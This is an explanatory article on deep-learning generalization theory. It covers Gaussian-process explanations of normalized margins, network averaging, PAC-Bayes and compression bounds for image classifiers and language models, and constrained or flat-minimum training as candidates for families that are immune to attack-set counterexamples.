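Farhang and colleagues use a model of infinitely wide networks to explain why margins matter in ordinary training but not in the counterexamples. The weights in layer l are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ²/d_{l−1}. As the width grows, the network's output becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The covariance between its values at x and x′ is σ^(2L) K(x, x′), where K depends on the inputs and the depth but not on σ.

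(This is exact if one multiplies the ReLU by √2, as in the thesis *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022), which gives a cleaner version of the derivation. Without that factor, the normalized margin changes only by a constant that depends on the depth.)

Now keep only the random functions that fit two-class training labels Y, each +1 or −1, with margin γ. The standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian distribution gives the output at a new input x:

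f(x) ~ Normal( γC₁, σ^(2L)C₂ ), where C₁ = K_x K⁻¹ Y and C₂ = K(x, x) − K_x K⁻¹ K_xᵀ.

K is the matrix of covariances between the training inputs for σ = 1, and K_x is the vector of their covariances with x. Neither C₁ nor C₂ depends on γ or σ.

The mean γC₁ is a prediction based on the training labels, and the rest is random noise. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is

(γ/σ^L) · C₁/√C₂.

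The factor γ/σ^L is the model's normalized margin. It corresponds to the Frobenius-normalized margin because a random matrix W_l with these variances has a Frobenius norm of about σ√d_l, so the product of the factors √d_l/‖W_l‖_F is about 1/σ^L.

Suppose C₁/√C₂ = 1 at some input. A randomly drawn function agrees with the sign of C₁ 54% of the time when the normalized margin is 0.1, 84% of the time when it is 1, and almost always when it is 10. As the margin grows, all the functions that fit the training data converge to the same classifier, the sign of C₁.

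A large margin thus removes noise but does not improve the underlying prediction, C₁. If C₁ usually has the right sign, as it may with true labels, a larger margin increases accuracy up to a limit. With random labels, C₁ is useless on new images, and a margin of 100 only makes the network follow it more closely. An attack set also changes C₁, since the network must fit 1,500 labels, most of them random. The model is therefore consistent with the positive results, the reversal and the attack-set twins.

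The model treats a trained network as a random draw from the functions that fit the data. Two groups of networks with the same outputs on the training images should then have the same average accuracy, whether they were found by gradient training or random sampling. Farhang and colleagues found that average accuracy differed at some widths, so at least for those networks, gradient training does not behave exactly like random sampling.

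### Averaging networks with small margins

The model makes a prediction that its authors could test. If one averages the outputs of k independently drawn functions with the same normalized margin, the mean stays at γC₁ but the variance falls to σ^(2L)C₂/k. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation becomes

√k · (γ/σ^L) · C₁/√C₂.

Averaging k networks should therefore have the same effect on predictions as multiplying the normalized margin by √k. In the example above, averaging 100 functions with a margin of 0.1 would raise the agreement with C₁ from 54% to 84%, the same as for a single function with a margin of 1. Reaching 84% with a margin of 0.001 would take a million functions.

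Farhang and colleagues tested this by training five-layer networks of width 2,048 to tell even from odd digits, using 1,000 MNIST images and target margins from 0.001 to 10. Test accuracy rose with both the margin and the number of networks averaged. A single network with a large margin was as accurate as the average of many networks with small margins, and the curves for real networks closely resembled those for the Gaussian process. These results support the model's qualitative prediction, but because the comparison was between the shapes of the curves, they do not establish that the exchange rate for real networks is exactly √k.

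Three of the same researchers had reported a similar result a year earlier in *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021). A majority vote among 501 seven-layer networks with small margins had a test error close to that of one network trained to a target margin of 100, and both did much better than a typical small-margin network.

The model also has a practical consequence for deep ensembles, which use the disagreement among several trained networks as a measure of uncertainty. If all the networks have large normalized margins, they may converge to nearly the same function and agree even where they are wrong. Farhang and colleagues suggest training the networks to small margins.

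### Bounding the average fit instead of the worst

The Gaussian process model also leads to a different kind of bound. Let P_Y be the probability that a function drawn before seeing the labels gives every training input its correct label. A PAC-Bayes bound then limits the average true error of the functions that fit the data. As Bernstein and colleagues show, with probability at least 1 − δ this average is at most

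1 − exp( −( ln(1/P_Y) + ln(2m/δ) ) / (m − 1) ).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound would be about 14% if P_Y were 2⁻²⁰⁰. For random two-class labels, P_Y is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ on average, and at that value the bound is about 51%, slightly worse than guessing. A few fits with very high error hardly affect the average error that this bound limits, whereas a uniform convergence bound would have to cover them.

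Bernstein and colleagues use a result from convex geometry to extend their analysis to the single classifier that the functions converge to at large margins. At any input, at least 1/e (about 37%) of the fitted functions agree with the sign of their average. So wherever the average is wrong, at least 37% of the functions are wrong, and the average's true error is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the functions' mean true error.

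The experiments on even and odd digits used a slightly looser version of these bounds that is easier to compute. The bound on the average fit was informative. Multiplying by e made the bound for the single classifier vacuous, though it was still almost ten times smaller than a Rademacher bound. The single classifier was much more accurate than a typical fit, so the two bounds ranked them in the wrong order. These guarantees apply to Gaussian processes and infinitely wide networks, and do not carry over automatically to networks of finite width.

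### How far the evidence goes

The main experiments all use at most 1,000 correctly labelled images, mostly from MNIST, and almost all the networks are fully connected. The reversal compares a single pair of networks in each condition. Larger networks can fit large attack sets, since Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10. But it is unclear whether they could do so while matching the normalized margins of an ordinary network trained on tens of thousands of images.

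A theorem about every network in a family must cover the ones that generalize badly, however they were found, so the artificial training methods do not weaken the experiments as evidence about such theorems. They do weaken them as evidence about why ordinary training works, because ordinary training sets do not contain two random labels for every correct one. Farhang and colleagues make this distinction, and suggest using similar experiments to look for families in which no network generalizes badly.

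They also describe their results as evidence about causes. The counterexamples show that the test error can change a great deal while the normalized margin stays the same, so the margin alone does not determine the error. But they do not show that the margin has no effect. In the reversal, the labels changed along with the margin, and random labels would make a network's predictions poor at any margin.

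The positive experiments come closer to showing a causal effect, because the labels stayed the same and three different ways of changing the normalized margin gave nearly the same curve. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation among networks that happen to have different margins.

However, the researchers could change the normalized margin only through the training target, and in all three experiments a larger margin also meant a larger target relative to the network's initial random outputs. A network with a tiny target can reach it with very small changes to its weights, so its output on a new image may still be mostly the random output it started with. The poor predictions could come from this leftover randomness rather than from the small margin itself. One could test this by subtracting each network's initial output, so that it starts at zero on every input, and checking whether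 networks with small target margins still predict badly.

Farhang and colleagues also suggest that normalized margin may be necessary for a complete explanation of generalization. Their experiments show that changing it can change test accuracy in one standard setting. Showing that it is necessary would require ruling out explanations that do not involve margins, including one based on the initial outputs.

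## What an immune family would need, and the candidates

In the discussion of their 2022 paper, Farhang and colleagues suggest using experiments like theirs to look for structural families that are immune to such counterexamples. They did not carry out this search, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published the results of one. The best candidates for an immune family come from other work, mostly on compression, random sampling and constrained training.

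### The requirement

Suppose a family H is fixed before the data arrive, and on more than a fraction δ of training sets it contains a network that fits every example but has a true error of at least r. Then every one-sided uniform convergence bound over H that holds with probability 1 − δ is at least r. The bound can fail on at most a fraction δ of training sets, so it holds on some training set where H contains such a network. That network has zero training error, so the gap between its true error and its training error is at least r, and the bound must be at least as large as the gap.

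For example, if 10% of training sets allow a perfect fit by a network with a true error of 65%, no bound with 95% confidence can be below 65%. The bad network can differ between training sets, and the argument works for a single data distribution.

An immune family must therefore exclude bad fits on all but a fraction δ of training sets. It must also usually contain the network that training finds, a property that *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* calls "useful".

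Either condition is easy to meet alone. A family containing a single network chosen in advance is immune, but training will almost never return that network. The set of all networks with a given large architecture contains whatever training returns, but it also contains the bad fits.

Letting H contain every network with a true error below 5% would meet both conditions, but checking whether a network belongs to H would then require knowing its true error. A useful constraint must be one that people can check without knowing that error, such as a limit on the network's weights or on the length of its description.

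Limiting the size of the weights is not enough for the linear example, because it does not exclude the reversed classifier. Requiring nearly the largest possible margin excludes it, but the set of classifiers that meet this requirement changes with the training set.

Excluding networks that fit the training data exactly but have high true error also gives a guarantee only for exact fits. An ordinary one-sided bound must cover inexact fits too, so if the family contains a network with 5% training error and 60% true error, the bound must be at least 55%. A two-sided bound must also cover data sets on which a good classifier has high training error.

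### Testing a candidate

The tools for a test already exist:

1. Choose the constraint before seeing the data, and enforce it throughout training, as Farhang and colleagues did for Frobenius norms.
2. Train on the correct labels. If the constraint prevents the network from predicting well, the family is not useful.
3. Train on random labels. If the network fits them, no bound over the family can be both small and valid for every distribution. This does not yet show that the family fails on the real data.
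4. Go back to the correct labels and add an attack set of extra images with wrong labels. Increase its size for as long as the network still fits all the correctly labelled images. The highest test error found in this way estimates a lower limit on any bound for that distribution.
5. Repeat with new training sets.

Step 5 needs few repetitions. If bad fits existed for at most 5% of training sets, an attack on one randomly drawn training set would succeed at most 5% of the time. A single success is therefore evidence, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true fraction is higher than 5%. Two successes in two attempts are evidence, at the same level, that it is higher than 22%.

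The test should also vary the number of training examples and the width of the network. The number of examples matters because a bound is useful only if the worst error in the family falls as data are added. The attack-set twins used 500 correct labels, and 1,000 wrong labels may do much less damage among 50,000. Width matters because a wider network may be able to represent bad fits that a narrower one cannot.

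The third is label noise, which makes the two conditions conflict. If a family must contain exact fits to 10,000 images, 1,000 of them with wrong labels, then it also contains networks that fit 9,000 correctly labelled images and an attack set of 1,000. The more wrong labels the networks must fit, the larger the attack sets the family must allow.

One bad network per training set is enough to refute immunity, however artificially someone found it. Failing to find one does not prove immunity, because the search may have missed it. Proving immunity takes a theorem that covers every member of the family. For instance, when AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the penalty may have ruled out such fits or only made them hard to reach.

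### Networks with short descriptions

For one kind of family, the theorem is already available. Consider all networks that a fixed code can describe in 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the finite-family bound on the gap is

√( (10,000 × ln 2 + ln 20) / 120,000 ) ≈ 0.24.

For networks that fit every training example, the faster rate gives a true error of at most about 0.12. This holds for every data distribution, so an attack can succeed only on the rare training sets that the bound excludes. A network described in 10,000 bits can store only about 3,010 random labels from ten classes. The chance that any network in the family fits 3,020 of them is below one in a billion.

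The hard part is finding a good network in such a small family. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, do this by training only a few numbers. They write the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ holds the random starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a short list of trainable numbers. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so only w needs describing. Training also rounds each entry of w to one of a few learned values, and a variable-length code gives the common values shorter names. With 1,000 entries, seven values and an average of 2 bits per entry, the description takes about 2,200 bits, including the table of values.

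Nobody has to fix the length in advance. The prior gives a network with an l-bit description a weight of roughly 2^(−l), which adds only about 2 ln l to the penalty. The guarantee then holds for all describable networks at once, so it is a uniform convergence bound in the broader sense, despite the PAC-Bayes name. The bounds on the true error were:

| Data set | Guessing | Bound, trained from scratch | Bound, pretrained on other data |
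|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | not tested |

All of these bounds beat random guessing, though only slightly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The compressed MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes. The best earlier bound of this kind was 46%, for a network of 6.23 kilobytes.

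The bounds also depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, any network that fitted them needed a longer description than the training data, and every bound was 100%. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks were no more compressible than fully connected ones, and their bounds were no better.

These guarantees cover only the compressed network. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary, uncompressed network can be related to the compressed one. They also acknowledge that their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalize better in practice.

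### Does a tight compression bound explain anything?

Zhang and Louis argue that it may not, and give two reasons. First, much of the bound comes from the compressed network's training error, which is large and grows with the number of examples until it tracks that network's test error. Ordinary networks reach almost zero training error, so such a bound may reflect how much compression damaged the network more than why the original generalizes.

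Second, the measured complexity hardly changes with the number of examples on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that the measure does not reflect how the difficulty of learning changes.

The first objection is the stronger one. A constant complexity is not a fault in itself, because the penalty still shrinks when it is divided by more examples, which is how classical theory explains why predictions improve with more data. Lotfi and colleagues also adjust the number of trainable entries to each problem, so the complexity can change. But neither point connects the compressed network to the one people use.

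Lotfi and colleagues make a similar criticism of bounds that use part of the training data to choose the prior. With such priors, their own bounds fall to 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10, but nearly all the learning then happens when the prior is constructed, and the bound is little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to held-out examples.

Bazinet and colleagues do bound the error of the network as trained. They find a simple surrogate with a good bound, then measure how often it and the original label fresh, unlabelled images differently. The original's true error is at most the surrogate's plus the rate of disagreement. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%, the compressed surrogate had a bound of about 20%, and allowing for disagreement added another 15 percentage points. The MNIST network had a test error of 0.50% and a bound of 3.45%.

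The surrogate in this case first trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the compressed part (about 0.03 kilobytes) improved it only marginally, if at all. The tightest bounds, 17.4% and 1.8%, came from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. This method can certify an unmodified network without labels for the extra images, but it explains little about why the network is good.

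### Compression bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models, including some with more than 800 million weights. It treated whole documents as the examples, and there are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to be compressed versions of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text.

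Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens as the data points instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. They use Azuma's inequality, which allows each term to depend on earlier ones. This gave informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, using only standard rounding of the weights after training.

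Take 2 bits per weight and the 1.2 trillion tokens of their data set. The description has 140 billion bits, and the penalty is

√( (140 × 10⁹ × ln 2) / (2 × 1.2 × 10¹²) ) ≈ 0.20

times the range of the loss. The rounded models still write good text. But the bound covers only fresh next tokens after the contexts in the data set, not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that many different tokens can follow the same context, so predicting them still requires generalization. In their tests, an approximation of this quantity had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

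Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpen the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. They study models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a given amount of computing. In their worked example, each weight takes 3 bits and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound adds about 1.8, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing.

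As such models grow, the ratio of weights to tokens stays the same, but the loss varies less and rounding does less harm, so the bounds improve. Finzi and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights. Their guarantee covers a rounded version of each model, with a little random guessing mixed into its predictions.

These models have 20 training tokens per weight, so they are not overparameterized by the usual rule of thumb. A bound based on parameter count alone can therefore be fairly informative, which it cannot be for an image classifier with a million weights and 50,000 images. But a bound of 1.8 nats is still very loose, because the actual gap between training and test loss is extremely small when a model sees most of its data only once or a few times.

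The newest results concern fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies models trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Zhu, Alur and Kang first train a large "teacher" without compression. They then train a "student" to imitate it by changing the original model through a tiny number of adjustable values, which they round afterwards. The bound depends only on the student's description, no matter how much search went into training the teacher.

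The model chooses its tokens at random, which adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues treat the random choices as noise drawn in advance, so that the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update. The added error is small if they sample many answers per prompt. With a 100-bit update and 10,000 prompts, the guaranteed accuracy would then be about 6 percentage points below the accuracy measured on those prompts, at 95% confidence.

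Across four kinds of task, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6% to 11% of the fine-tuned model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning. The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher. It explains only the improvement from fine-tuning and treats what the original model had already learned as fixed in advance.

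### Averages over random networks

If most fits are good, bounding the average allows for a few bad ones. Farhang and colleagues suggest controlled experiments for this approach too, on distributions of networks instead of families.

The **marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound** has the same form as Bernstein and colleagues' bound for Gaussian processes, which depends on the probability P_Y that a random function fits every training label. A bound of 10% with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 requires P_Y to be at least about 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, whereas coin flips would match all the labels with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 1,500 bits play the same role as a description's length, but nobody has to write the network down.

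This function-based bound correctly ranked two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in Zhang and Louis's experiments. It also followed the different rates at which the test errors fell with more data. On 10,000 FashionMNIST images, it rose steadily as they randomized more of the labels, and it responded correctly when they permuted the pixels.

The bound does not depend on the trained weights. This makes it stable, but it also means the bound cannot reflect real differences between training methods, such as the choice of optimizer or learning rate. Zhang and Louis calculate P_Y with a Gaussian process, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network. The calculation therefore leaves out feature learning, in which a finite network adapts its internal representation to the data. For some data sets, feature learning strongly affects how fast the error falls.

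The guarantee also covers the average error over random fits, not the error of the trained network. If the average true error is 10%, up to a fifth of the fits could have an error of 50% or more, and the bound does not rule out that the trained network is one of them.

Other results limit how common bad fits are. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a guarantee for a network found by drawing weights at random until one fits, again in terms of the probability of fitting. *Deep lifts* (2026) allows k of the m training labels to be arbitrary. It assumes that a smaller, stable network fits all the examples, including the arbitrary ones. Apart from a small probability that no such network exists, the chance that a random fit has an error above t is then at most

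F × e^(−t(m − k)),

where F grows exponentially with the size of the smaller network and with the precision that its weights require.

With t = 0.1 and 10,000 reliable labels, the exponential is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the bound is useful as long as F is well below e¹⁰⁰⁰. Bad fits are then extremely rare, even though the training set includes wrong labels. Some bad fits may still exist, and a uniform convergence bound would have to cover them.

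### Networks with limits enforced during training

Compression changes the network, and the random-sampling results cover an average. If training enforces a limit on the weights from the start, the trained network belongs to the family without later modification.

Recent optimizers make spectral norms easy to limit. Muon replaces each update of a weight matrix by one whose spectral norm is at most about the learning rate η. With weight decay λ, a step multiplies the matrix by 1 − ηλ and then adds the update. If the spectral norm was at most 1/λ before the step, it is at most

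(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

afterwards. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves a version of this for every layer and every training step, with a small allowance for updates that are slightly too large. If the starting weights exceed the limit, their norm takes its place. The product of the layers' limits then controls how far an altered input can change the margin.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares several ways of enforcing such limits on transformers. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can enlarge the difference between two inputs. Training with Muon gave lower limits and better performance than training with the standard optimizer, AdamW. Neither paper derives a useful bound on the true error from these limits.

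The 2017 margin bound would not provide one either. If each of a network's ten layers has a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix with every singular value equal to 1, the product of the spectral norms is 1, the ideal case. But the other factor in the spectral complexity, measured from zero reference matrices, is 10^(3/2) × 1,000, or about 31,600. With 60,000 inputs of length B, no margin can exceed √2 B, so the main term of the bound is at least about 90, before constants and logarithms.

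A better proof might help, but a Lipschitz limit alone is not enough. Suppose a good two-class function has Lipschitz constant L and a margin of at least γ on both training and fresh images. Images of opposite classes must then be at least 2γ/L apart. If fresh images are also at least that far from every training image of their own class, some other function with the same L and γ fits the training set and gets every fresh image wrong. This is possible because a function with Lipschitz constant L can change from γ to −γ over a distance of 2γ/L.

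This condition is plausible for photographs, since two pictures of cats can differ in most of their pixels. Networks with limited spectral norms are only some of the functions with a given Lipschitz constant, so they may not include the bad function. Researchers could search for it directly by running an attack-set experiment with fixed limits on the spectral norms.

### The flattest exact fits

For unmodified networks that fit their data exactly, the closest result to a proof of immunity concerns flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) measure the flatness of an exact fit by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights and is small when the solution is flat.

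Flatness alone cannot exclude bad fits. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes the trace but not the predictions, so this rescaling can make many bad fits flatter.

However, rescaling can lower the trace only so far. If one unit's outgoing weight contributes 1 to the trace and its incoming weights contribute 100, rescaling by α changes the total to α² + 100/α², which is never less than 20. Vardhan and colleagues ask whether bad fits can reach the lowest trace of any exact fit.

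They study two-layer networks trained on Gaussian inputs, with as many examples m as input coordinates and at least as many hidden units. The labels are real numbers that depend on only a few directions in the input. For ReLU networks, they prove two results, each with high probability:

- A natural class of bad fits, whose incoming weights point away from the important directions, has a trace at least about √m times the minimum. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithms. No rescaling removes it.
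- If the labels are a sum of functions of single directions, the noise is low and the network can represent the labels closely, every exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a small true error. The error falls as a power of m.

The second result excludes all bad fits, including any constructed with an attack set. It applies to the original network whenever training reaches a nearly flattest fit, but the theorem does not prove that training reaches one. The minimum trace also depends on the training set, so the guarantee covers a set of networks that changes with the data, as it does for near-largest margins.

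The assumptions about the inputs matter too. Vardhan and colleagues discuss an earlier counterexample by Wen and colleagues, in which a two-layer network with biases learns an XOR problem with input coordinates of +1 or −1, and some of the flattest fits generalize poorly. The proof relies heavily on the inputs being discrete, so the counterexample does not contradict the result for Gaussian inputs. Photographs satisfy neither assumption, and no comparable theorem covers deep image classifiers.
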